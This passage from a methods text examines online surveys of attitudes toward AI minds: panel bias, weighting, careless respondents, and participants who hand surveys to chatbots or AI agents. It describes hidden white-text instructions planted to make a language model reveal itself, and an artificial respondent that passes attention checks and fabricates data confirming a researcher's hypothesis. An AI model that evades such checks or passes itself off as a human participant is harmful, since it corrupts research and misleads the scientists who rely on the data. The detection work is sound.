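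Researchers often know little about how a panel found its members. In *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer reports that one company told him it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to mean a banner advertisement on social media. Some companies also use routers, programs that send each person to whichever survey needs them. If a router sends all the beer drinkers to a survey about beer, a survey about chewing gum will contain none, and the researcher who commissioned it won't know.

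In 2021 Pew Research Center (2023), an American polling organisation, compared the accuracy of probability-based panels and opt-in samples. It gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three sources of each kind, and compared their answers with 28 benchmarks from official records or high-quality federal surveys. For each question it averaged the differences between the survey's percentages and the benchmark percentages, and then averaged the results across all 28 questions. The average error was twice as large for the opt-in samples as for the probability-based panels.

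Random samples have problems too, because people can refuse to answer. Verasight, which sells surveys and so has an interest in the matter, points out that in the 2020 American election all 81 probability-based samples it examined overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. Even in a large academic election study in which 36.7% of those invited took part, supporters of Donald Trump were less likely to respond. On Pew's evidence, random samples still give more accurate percentages than samples of volunteers, because people can't choose to join them without being drawn.

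Researchers have no benchmark for what the nation thinks about wronging machines, so they have to judge a panel by how well it does on other subjects and by whether different panels agree about machines. There is now a good example of two panels that disagree about them.

### The AIMS survey and its two panels

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies how people respond to digital minds, has surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. In 2021, participants attributed more of a mind to AI and showed more moral concern for its welfare than the researchers had predicted. Both mind attribution and moral concern had risen significantly by 2023.

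Most answers changed less than this suggests. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) made 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and reported nine as statistically significant. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about five. A change shared by several related questions is therefore better evidence than a change in any single one.

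In November and December 2024, the researchers put the next wave's questions to two samples. One was 1,099 adults recruited through Ipsos and several other large panels, and the other was 1,510 adults on Prolific with the "representative sample" option switched on (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Both samples were close to the census on age and sex, but their answers differed significantly on 82% of the items.

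| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Works with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Has had a conversation with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
| No experience with AI or robots of the kinds listed | 48% | 16% |
| Believes that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

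The last row uses answers weighted to the census, and the others are raw figures. The samples also differed in income, with 47% of Ipsos participants and 6% of Prolific participants reporting $100,000 or more. That gap is so wide that the two groups may have been reporting different kinds of income.

The Prolific participants had far more experience of AI, showed less moral concern for it and felt less threatened by it. They were also less likely to think that sentient AI already exists, but more likely to say that it could exist. A researcher who used Prolific to find out how Americans regard a machine that reports suffering would noticeably underestimate their sympathy for it.

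The Ipsos figures may be wrong too. Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative, and it matches the census on more characteristics than the Prolific sample, including region, education and income. But they describe quotas rather than a random draw, and the panel members also signed up to take surveys. The comparison shows that at least one of the samples misses the national figure on most items, but without a probability sample we can't tell how far off each one is. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, advises against calling volunteer samples "representative" and, as Langer notes, considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for them.

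The choice of panel can also hide a trend or create one. In the samples from Ipsos and its partners, support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If the researchers had switched to Prolific for the last wave, they would have seen 58% in 2021 and 57% in 2024, and might have concluded that support had barely changed. Even with the same suppliers each time, some of the eight-point rise could come from changes in who belongs to their panels, and Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that the survey ran again in 2025, along with a supplement.

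### Weighting by AI use

If a panel contains too many people who use AI, it seems natural to count each of them for less. Suppose 30% of adults have talked with an AI but 65% of a panel have. The researcher asks 1,000 panel members whether the owner wrongs the robot gardener. Of the 650 users, 60% say yes, and of the 350 non-users, 40% do. The raw figure is

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 40% = 53%.

To weight it, she divides each group's share of the population by its share of the panel. Each user then counts as 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46 of a person, and each non-user as 0.70 / 0.35, or two people. The weighted figure is

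0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 40% = 46%.

Weighting makes the result somewhat less precise, because it now depends heavily on the answers of 350 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 650, so the weighted figure is about as precise as one from 650 people who needed no weighting. When Pauketat and colleagues weighted their Prolific sample to the census, its effective size fell from 1,510 to 1,269.

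The 46% is right only if non-users on the panel answer like non-users elsewhere, and they may not. Someone who fills in online studies every week but has never tried a chatbot may have decided against chatbots, whereas most non-users have simply never got round to trying one. Suppose that 50% of non-users in the country would say yes, rather than 40% as on the panel. The true figure would then be 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 50% = 53%, the same as the researcher's uncorrected figure. The panel would have had too many users and unrepresentative non-users, and the two errors would have cancelled out.

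Similarly, weighting the Prolific participants in AIMS by their exposure to AI would widen the gap between them and the Ipsos participants. People with more exposure tended to show more moral concern for AI. The Prolific participants had more exposure than the Ipsos participants but showed less concern, so the weighting would lower their average further.

Pauketat and colleagues used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate how much of the gap between the two samples' averages came from differences in make-up, such as age, income, politics and experience with AI. These differences accounted for only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern. For mind perception, the Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample 40.6, and the differences accounted for −44% of the gap. This means that if the two samples had been alike in these respects, the estimated gap would have been about seven points instead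 of five. The researchers didn't measure whatever makes people on Prolific see less of a mind in machines, so weighting can't correct for it. Langer lists eight studies, on quite different subjects, in which statistical adjustment did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

### Comparisons and percentages

An unrepresentative sample is less of a problem for a researcher who compares two versions of a story than for one who reports a single percentage. Suppose she compares the gardener with and without pain on a panel that attracts people who are cold towards robots. Because she assigns the versions at random, their coldness lowers both averages about equally and largely cancels out when she subtracts one from the other. The difference is a fair estimate of how much the gardener's pain changes the answers of the people who took part.

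The effect may still lack external validity, meaning that it may not hold for other people, cases or settings. If the robot's pain adds 20 percentage points to the share who condemn the owner, among both users and non-users of AI, it adds 20 points in any mixture of the two, so the panel's proportion of AI users doesn't bias the estimate.

Now suppose the researcher varies the robot's voice. Among people who have never talked with an AI, a human voice raises the share who condemn the owner by ten percentage points. Among people who have, it lowers the share by five points, because they have heard many charming machine voices and grown suspicious of them. On a panel with 65% users, the overall effect is 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 5, or about a quarter of a point, and she reports that voices don't matter. If only 30% of the country are users, the effect there is 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 5, or 5.5 points,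 so her conclusion is wrong for the country even though random assignment worked perfectly.

In 2007 Converse and Epley reported that Americans in a nationally representative sample became more opposed to abortion if they first had to say what God thinks about it. In 2015 Mullinix and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect on Mechanical Turk. Many workers there are atheists, and a question about God's opinion presumably doesn't influence people who don't believe in God.

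To generalise from her panel, the researcher needs a reason to think that the people missing from it would respond to the change in the story roughly as its members do. This is plausible for pain, since most people know what pain is and think it bad. It is doubtful for a robot's voice or manners, because people's experience with talking machines varies a lot and is changing fast. She can compare the effect among users and non-users of talking machines in her own data, but this takes a large sample. With two groups of equal size, she needs about four times as many people to estimate the difference between the two effects as precisely as a single overall effect.

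Random assignment also does not help with comparisons between kinds of people, such as whether robot owners are kinder to robots than other people are. Self-selection can even create a correlation between unrelated traits. Suppose that, of 400 people, 100 are keen on both technology and moral questions, 100 only on technology, 100 only on moral questions, and 100 on neither. The two interests are unrelated in this group. If everyone with at least one of them joins a panel, half of its 200 technology enthusiasts are keen on moral questions, but so are all of its other 100 members, because that interest was their only reason for joining. A researcher who studied only the panel would wrongly conclude that liking technology makes people less interested in moral questions.

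Pekari et al. compared opt-in panels with probability-based surveys on this kind of relationship between variables, using questions whose true values they mostly knew. The opt-in panels' results were not consistent or reproducible enough for them to recommend such data without caution.

### AI researchers and the public

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and her colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public the same questions in May 2024. For the public, they used a Prolific "representative sample" of 825 adults. For the researchers, they emailed a random selection of people who had published at leading machine learning venues in 2022. The invitation reached 9,407 people, and 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question.

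The two groups made similar forecasts. The median researcher put the chance that some AI already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public at 5%. For 2034 the figures were 25% and 30%, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. The public thought it more likely that no AI would ever have subjective experience, with a median of 25% compared with the researchers' 10%.

The public and the researchers disagreed more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, while 17% of researchers agreed and 59% disagreed. Most of the public (66%) wanted governments to regulate immediately, but researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against.

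A random draw doesn't help much when 94% of the people drawn never answer. If 17% of those who replied think that nobody should build such systems, but 30% of those who ignored the email do, the formula for self-selection gives about 29% for all the researchers. The team sensibly described the survey in the email only as related to AI, so nobody could decline because they found talk of machine feelings silly. They also offered a $50 voucher, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to reply. But people could still stop once they saw the questions, and 80 of the 582 didn't finish.

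The public sample may have made the disagreement look smaller than it is. In the AIMS survey later that year, people on Prolific perceived less threat from AI and showed less support for a ban than people on the other panels. If Prolific participants differ from the general public in the same direction, the public is even more cautious than the 825 participants were, and its views are further from the researchers'.

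Surveys with similar samples can conflict because they word questions or count answers differently. In May, 31% of the Prolific participants agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Six months later, 57% of the AIMS participants on Prolific, who were recruited with similar quotas, supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion and count "somewhat agree" as support, whereas the May survey offered a neutral midpoint. Leaving out the May participants who neither agreed nor disagreed raises agreement from 31% to 43%, which closes almost half of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the wording, such as "sentient" instead of "subjective experience". The full 26-point gap is nearly three times the nine-point difference between Prolific and Ipsos, so a researcher with a fixed budget may do better to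 test a second wording than to buy a better sample.

### Whether intuitions differ across cultures

All these samples leave out most of the world's people. This matters more for a claim about "our" concept of wronging someone if philosophical intuitions vary widely between peoples, and experimental philosophers disagree about how much they vary.

In the early 2000s, many experimental philosophers thought that intuitions varied greatly between demographic groups and between situations. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, argues that later research points to surprisingly similar patterns of intuition in both cases. He admits that he would have predicted large effects in every experiment he reviews, and that he has no idea why they did not appear.

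Knobe accepts that people disagree with one another. He reanalysed a large cross-cultural study by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues, in which participants read about a universe where everything is determined and said whether someone there could have free will. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no, so about half of them must be wrong, whichever answer is right. This split could arise because nearly everyone in some cultures says yes and nearly everyone in others says no, which would be instability. It could also arise because people everywhere feel pulled both ways, so that every culture is divided. Knobe thinks most of our disagreements are of this second kind.

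Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery reply that Knobe understates the variation. Both worked on the Gödel study, which found a difference between Western and East Asian participants. Sytsma and colleagues also report that studies of free will across languages show "notable variation". The studies they cite for this include the one by Hannikainen and colleagues that Knobe reanalysed.

If the same study can appear on both sides, part of the dispute must be about how much variation counts as a lot. Knobe defines instability as dramatic variation, with one pattern of intuition in some groups and a very different one in others. By that standard, a country where 45% say yes and one where 60% do are fairly similar. Someone reporting what most people think would call them different, since only the second has a majority for yes.

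The two sides may also have different quantities in mind. Suppose that in one country 80% condemn the gardener's owner if the robot feels pain and 50% if it doesn't, while in another the figures are 60% and 30%. Pain makes a difference of 30 percentage points in both countries, which supports Knobe. But the share who condemn the owner of an unfeeling robot is 50% in one country and 30% in the other, which supports Stich and Machery. Knobe's view is therefore somewhat reassuring for a researcher testing whether judgements depend on pain, but Stich and Machery's should concern a researcher who wants to say that common sense condemns the owner.

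Relying on Knobe's conclusion for machines would be risky. If people everywhere are puzzled by free will in much the same way, the cause may be something old and widely shared in human minds. Talking machines are new, and people's experience of them depends on where they live, what they can afford and which films they have seen. The AIMS survey found clear differences between two groups of Americans with a similar mix of ages and sexes, questioned during the same two months.

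Much of the evidence about machines also comes from Americans. The Polish survey about ChatGPT is an exception, but comparing its ratings with American ones would reveal little about culture, because the questions and dates were different. To study culture, a researcher has to plan the comparison from the start. For the gardener story, she could recruit participants in the same way in, say, the United States, Poland and Japan, during the same month, and record how much each participant uses AI. One translator would translate the story into the local language, and another, who hasn't seen the original, would translate it back into English. The researcher could then check whether "wrongs the robot" had become "damages the robot".

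Comparing the robot with the dog and the painting also helps when participants come from different countries. People in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale more than people in others, and this can look like a moral difference. If Japanese participants rate harm to the robot, the dog and the painting each a point lower than Americans do, they are probably just using the scale more cautiously. If only the robot's rating differs, the difference is more likely to be about the robot.

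## Inattentive, confused and AI-assisted participants

A well-chosen sample is of little use if participants don't read the story, understand it and answer for themselves. Suppose three people rate the wrongness of harming the robot gardener at 4 out of 7. The first clicked the middle button without reading. The second read carefully but thought a person was controlling the robot remotely. The third pasted the page into a chatbot and copied its answer. The three answers are identical in the data, but a safeguard that catches the first person may miss the other two.

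### Not trying

Ideally, a participant reads the question, works out what it means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and chooses the answer that matches. Pölzler's *Insufficient Effort Responding in Experimental Philosophy* discusses people who could take these steps but don't make the effort. Boredom is one cause. In a long personality survey by Meade and Craig, fewer than 5% of participants failed attention checks near the start, but 25% failed them towards the end.

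Estimates of how many participants make too little effort range from 3% to 61%, mainly because researchers use different samples and define failure differently. Pölzler settles on roughly 10% for self-report surveys in general. Even in a philosophy study that took only about five minutes, 17.92% of participants failed an attention check with the instruction to pick the leftmost of five boxes. Pölzler also had to exclude one of the 53 respondents to his survey of experimental philosophers about this problem.

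A failure rate doesn't directly measure how many people were careless. In another check in the same short study, participants had to pick any box except the leftmost, and only 8.65% failed. But someone who clicks at random has a four in five chance of passing that check. If random clicking had caused all the failures, about 43% of participants would have been clicking at random, compared with 22% for the first check. Some people presumably misread the instruction.

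Random answers usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose people who try rate harm to a robot that feels pain at 5 on average, and harm to one that feels nothing at 4. Random clickers average 4, the middle of the scale, whichever story they get. If 10% of each group click at random, the difference between the groups is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The effect has shrunk by a tenth. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the researcher needs about 23% more people (1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.23). This assumes that random answers are no more spread out than real ones. Random answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, so if the standard deviation of real ratings is 1.5, she needs about 35% more people than she had planned. If she could identify and remove every random clicker, she would need to recruit only 11% more people to end up with the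 planned number of careful ones.

Pölzler describes a study in which Osborn and Blanchard compared two teaching methods. They found no significant difference at first, but when they removed the students who had answered at random, the effect became significant and 42% larger.

Random answers can also create an apparent belief in machine minds. Suppose participants rate how much a machine can feel from 0 (nothing) to 4 (a great deal), and those who try give it an average of 0.3. Random clickers average 2. If they make up 10% of the sample, the overall average is

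0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.47.

The researcher might report that people attribute a little feeling to machines, even though more than a third of the average rating comes from participants who didn't read the question. Random clicking raises averages near the bottom of a scale, because there is hardly any room below them, and lowers averages near the top. If careful participants give a human being an average rating of 3.8, the same 10% of participants clicking at random bring it down to 3.62. The average ratings for the machine and the human are then closer together than they would be among careful participants alone.

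Ratings of an object that nobody believes can feel help to show how much of this noise there is. In the study of 26 entities by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, participants who passed all four attention checks rated a plate's capacity for experience at 3.6 out of 100 on average. Random clicks on that scale would average about 50, so at most about 7% of these participants could have been clicking at random, even if everyone else answered 0.

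Participants who click at random can make two unrelated ratings look related. Suppose careful participants rate a machine's feelings and the moral concern it deserves independently, both from 0 to 4, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on each. Another 10% of the sample click at random and average 2 on both ratings, well above the careful participants. The correlation is then about 0.33 in the whole sample, although it is zero among careful participants. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that people base their moral concern for a machine on the feelings they attribute to it.

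To prevent some of this, Pölzler recommends keeping long studies short, explaining why the research matters and asking participants to type a promise to answer carefully. Higher pay seems to make little difference in surveys of opinion, except perhaps in poorer countries. To detect the rest, he recommends using several different checks, because nobody pays attention all the time and each check catches only some kinds of carelessness. He suggests flagging people who fail about a quarter of them. Each check must have only one sensible answer. Some researchers have used the statement "I work twenty-eight hours in a typical work day", but an exhausted nurse who is paying attention might agree with it as a joke.

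Timing has the advantage that participants can't notice it. Pölzler cites an average reading speed of 300 words a minute and suggests setting the limit at half or two thirds of that. Taken literally, this would flag most ordinary readers, because 300 words a minute exceeds both limits. It makes more sense to halve the time instead of the speed. An average reader needs about two minutes for a 600-word study, so someone who finishes in less than one has probably skipped part of it.

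A long run of identical answers is another common warning sign, but it can be misleading in studies about machines. Someone who is sure that robots feel nothing will sincerely rate a robot 0 for pain, fear, hunger and joy. Researchers can tell this participant from a careless one by asking the same questions about a dog. A participant who also rates the dog 0 for everything either isn't reading the questions or holds a very unusual view.

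### Not understanding

Some participants try hard and still misunderstand the story. Philosophical cases often depend on one odd detail, such as a robot screaming but feeling nothing, and a reader who misses it will judge a different case. In a study by Roberts and colleagues that Pölzler mentions, 18.04% of participants failed at least one of two simple comprehension checks about the story.

Poor English can also make answers look automated. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Litman traced such answers to people in other countries who barely spoke English and were taking surveys for money.

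Confused participants tend to make the same mistake, so their answers don't scatter evenly around the middle of the scale. Suppose, as in the earlier example with four robots, people rate harm at 5.5 if the robot feels pain and at 2.5 if it feels nothing. If 20% of those who read the second version answer in good faith but overlook the word "nothing" and assume from the screams that the robot feels pain, the average for that version rises to 3.1. The difference between the versions then falls from 3 points to 2.4.

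A yes-or-no comprehension check catches only half of those who guess, so if 30% of participants fail it, up to 60% may have been guessing. A question with five options would be harder to pass by luck, and so would two questions with different correct answers.

Experimental philosophers sometimes exclude so many people on these grounds that it is unclear whom the results describe. It is better to make the story easier to follow. In the fake-barn case, a driver looks at the one real barn in an area full of convincing barn fronts, and participants say whether he knows it is a barn. Adding a simple picture to the case significantly reduced the number of exclusions. A picture of a robot, however, also shows what the machine looks like, which may affect how people judge it. A plain diagram showing which parts of the story are true of which robot would avoid this.

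Pölzler and Jennifer Wright explained an unfamiliar philosophical distinction, tested participants on it, and showed the explanation again to anyone who failed. They treated many failures on the second attempt as some evidence of low effort. Giving people a second attempt keeps more of them in the study, but those who see the explanation twice may also be more influenced by its wording.

Sometimes the researcher should study the confusion itself. If she wants to know why some people think chatbots have feelings, she may find that they believe a person is typing the replies. If she excluded them for failing a comprehension check, she would miss this explanation.

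### Excluding people without biasing the result

A comprehension check can exclude people for their opinions. Suppose a story describes a robot as feeling pain, and 60% of participants condemn the robot's owner. A quarter of the participants don't believe any robot could feel pain, and only 20% of these doubters condemn the owner. If the check asks "Does the robot feel pain?", the doubters may answer no, and the researcher excludes them for misunderstanding. Among the people left, 73% condemn the owner. The 13-percentage-point increase comes entirely from removing people who understood the story but disagreed with it. Asking what is true "according to the story" prevents most of these exclusions.

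Attention checks can also bias a sample. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) argue in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* that these checks and performance cutoffs may mostly remove people who are less conscientious or have more symptoms of ADHD. They call this a "shadow" bias because researchers rarely notice or report it. Some studies also link low effort to being young, male or less educated, although Pölzler finds the evidence somewhat contradictory. If younger people are both more likely to fail the checks and more used to talking with machines, the remaining sample will underrepresent people with that experience, adding to the bias from self-selection into the panel.

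Any exclusion that differs between the versions of a story undoes the random assignment, as dropping everyone who doubts the robot's pain does. For example, an attention check may exclude 20% of the people who read a dull version but only 5% of those who read a gripping one. Attention checks should therefore come before participants read their version. Comprehension checks have to come afterwards, so the researcher should report how many people failed them in each version.

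A researcher should decide on her exclusion rules before collecting any data. Suppose she has four possible rules (a reading speed limit, an attention check, a comprehension check and a test for identical answers) and can apply or ignore each one. She can then draw up to 16 samples from the same data. If she looks at the results first, she can find a respectable reason for choosing whichever sample supports her hypothesis. Preregistering the rules prevents this. Pölzler also recommends letting everyone finish the study, so that the researcher can report the results with and without the exclusions. To make up for the people excluded, he suggests recruiting 10%, or preferably 20%, more participants.

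More controversially, he recommends withholding some or all pay from participants who clearly made no effort, provided that the instructions warn them. He worries that a panel will deteriorate if people earn the same whether or not they read the materials. But every check catches some honest participants, who would also lose pay. It seems fairer to pay everyone and exclude doubtful answers from the analysis.

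### Letting a language model answer

Participants can use a chatbot at any stage of a study, for example to translate the story if their English is weak or to write their answers if they are in a hurry. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) calls this partial mediation and distinguishes it from full delegation, in which an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, completes the whole study. Mechanical Turk and Prolific both prohibit AI tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*.

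Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to measure how often people break this rule. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. They also suspected anyone who pasted text at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI. On the basic five-minute version, they suspected 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

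Nobody knows which of these people used a language model. Researchers who rely on the records can wrongly suspect someone who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who photographs the screen and retypes a chatbot's reply. Two researchers also judged the answers by their style. They thought that 11 of the suspected participants had written their own answers, and they suspected six others whose records had raised no suspicion.

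Answers to harmless questions gave some clues about who had used a chatbot. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one other participant did. The others more often named a relative, a friend or a performer. These clues may not stay useful for long, because they depend on which chatbots people use and how they use them.

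Excluding fast participants would not have caught the suspected chatbot users. They took about ten minutes and the others about six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 67.4% of the suspected users passed the comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested answered it correctly. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, language-model use and low effort often occur in the same person.

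Xu and Malkin tried two ways to stop participants from using AI, with mixed results. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to agree not to use it, and suspected use fell from four people to none, though the drop could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% of responses had no keystroke records, which suggests that those participants had tampered with the page. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to record pasting but not to block it.

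In a pilot study on Prolific by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Their 2025 paper describes up to 45% of submissions as evidently shaped by language models. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, says only that 45% copied or pasted. The figure supports no more than that, because people also copy text to look up a word.

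In their main study, Rilla and colleagues added an instruction in white text that people couldn't see but software could read. It led 16 participants (1.6%) to include the irrelevant word "hazelnut" in an answer. Only two of the 16 also scored low on reCAPTCHA, a widely used bot test. A few participants passed all the tests but gave identical nonsensical answers.

Researchers disagree about how to handle suspicious answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers, mostly in language technology, who had collected written answers online. Forty-four had noticed language-model use in their data. More than half of those 44 excluded the affected answers, while about one in seven included them without special treatment.

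### Whether AI agents are already taking surveys

Full delegation to an AI would be a more serious problem, because no human would need to read the story. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports an artificial respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to confirm it. A coherent answer is therefore no longer good evidence that a participant is human, though this result doesn't show how many AI agents are taking surveys.

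In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a panel that checks identities and watches for unusual behaviour over time. They also complain that nobody can verify Westwood's results because he has withheld his code. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in the question, though this doesn't make their distinction less useful.

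*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also from Prolific, describes the largest count of agents, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged around 16% of the 400 responses from Mechanical Turk as probably not human, but fewer than 1% of the roughly 4,800 from the other platforms. The flagged answers were poor, whereas the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged answers therefore probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades.

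In a trial, Prolific's detection tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But those 125 came from only five systems, one of which Prolific had built. An agent designed to avoid detection might be caught less often. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool.

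Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual response times in one of their datasets might mean that bots had already entered Prolific. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues concede that their evidence was insufficient, but still think the danger is real. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) describe tests that separated verified human participants from three AI agents in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They then used these tests on seven platforms and report that the results varied widely.

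The evidence so far suggests that people who copy answers from chatbots are a bigger problem than AI agents working alone, and that Mechanical Turk is a poor choice for this kind of research. But most of the data are from 2025 or early 2026, and agents are improving quickly.

Asking participants not to use AI can stop some commercial agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three agents on their survey 90 times each. Google's Gemini never completed it. When the survey included this request, Anthropic's Claude completed none of its 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed seven. In 61 of the 63 surveys that the agents completed, they reported that AI had been used. But someone determined to cheat could give an agent other instructions.

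### Whether model-written answers would bias surveys about machines

A chatbot that answers a survey about machine minds is answering about things like itself, unlike one that answers a survey about drones. Its developer may also have trained it to discuss machine minds in a particular way. Rilla and colleagues received one answer that included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In a study of whether people think machines can feel, a less obvious chatbot answer could be mistaken for a human opinion.

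The direction of the bias would depend on the chatbot. Suppose 60% of participants who answer for themselves condemn the gardener's owner, and everyone who uses a chatbot submits an answer condemning her. If 8% of the sample use one, the result rises to about 63%. If 84% do, it rises to about 94%, and most of the answers come from the chatbot. If the chatbot always excused her instead, the same shares would lower the result to about 55% and 10%.

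AI-assisted answers can also distort a comparison between two versions of the story, because a chatbot may react to the change more strongly than people do. Suppose people rate harm to the two robots at 5.5 and 2.5, while a chatbot that has picked up the philosophical view being tested gives 7 and 1. If 10% of participants submit the chatbot's ratings, the average difference grows from 3 points to 3.3. Random clicking by the same number of people would have reduced it to 2.7. A larger sample would make the exaggerated effect look more certain.

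Participants are probably more likely to use a chatbot for open questions than for ratings. Asking "Why did you give that answer?" helps to separate people who care about the robot from those who care about property. But a participant may choose a rating herself and then have a chatbot invent the reason. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in the other answers. If the same happened in the gardener study, one answer would mention the robot, the owner, property and effects on others, and the researcher couldn't tell which of them had influenced the participant's rating.

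Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users differed from the other participants on six of nine multiple-choice questions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. These differences may reflect the recruitment platforms rather than a bias towards technology in chatbots, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. Xu and Malkin also can't tell whether the suspected users had a chatbot choose these answers or clicked without thinking.

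Excluding participants suspected of using AI creates its own bias in this field. In the AIMS survey, people with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, so removing AI users could make the public seem less concerned about machines than it is. Warnings about AI use can also affect responses. Rilla and colleagues use the term "spillover" for changes in behaviour that occur because participants expect language models to be involved, even when none are. A page about the dangers of AI-written answers, placed just before a story about a suffering robot, may affect how people judge the robot.

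Before starting a study, a researcher can estimate the risk from AI-assisted participants by giving her questionnaire to several current chatbots, perhaps fifty times each. If their ratings are close to those of people she has interviewed in person, a few undetected participants who use chatbots will change the averages little. If the ratings differ sharply, she can calculate, as above, how many such participants it would take to produce her result.

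### What each safeguard costs

The researcher can't use every safeguard in a five-minute study, so she has to choose those that protect the answers she most depends on.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for careful answers without AI | Low effort, AI use | Draws attention to AI before the story; determined cheats ignore it |
| Attention checks before the story | Low effort | May remove distractible people unevenly; AI agents can pass |
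| Minimum reading time | Low effort | Flags some fast readers; misses slow chatbot users |
| Same questions about a dog and a plate | Low effort | Makes the study longer, which can itself reduce effort |
| Simpler wording or a diagram | Misunderstanding | May lose a detail that the philosophical claim needs |
| Comprehension check with a second chance | Misunderstanding | Takes time and emphasises the details it asks about |
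| Record copying and pasting | AI use | Reduces privacy, so participants must be told; flags people who draft elsewhere |
| Block pasting | AI use | Annoys honest participants; produced many useless answers on Mechanical Turk |
| Ask at the end whether they used AI | AI use | Takes seconds, but many users will deny it |
| Instructions in hidden text | AI use | Screen readers may read them aloud to blind participants; newer agents may ignore them |
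| Spoken answers or live interviews | All three | Expensive; reduces privacy and may make people answer more politely |
| Preregistered exclusion rules | Biased choices by the researcher | Leaves less room to deal with unexpected problems |
| Results with and without exclusions | Bias from the exclusions themselves | Requires a second analysis, and the two results may conflict |

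## One study worked through, from claim to verdict

Lima and colleagues used AI-generated art in some of the few experiments designed to test the relational view of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. They found almost no effect on how people regard the machine. Before concluding that this result counts against the relational view, or that experiments can't test the view, we need to check what the philosophers claim, what the participants did and how large an effect the experiments could have missed.

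### From a philosophical claim to ten pictures

Gunkel holds that we have to respond to others "even before we know anything at all about them and their inner working". Coeckelbergh suggests that a social robot could have indirect standing, based on its value to people, if its user has a one-directional relationship with it and has come to feel attachment and empathy. Psychologists usually ask how beliefs about a machine's mind affect the way people deal with it. Lima and colleagues instead asked whether dealing with a machine changes what people think of its mind and standing.

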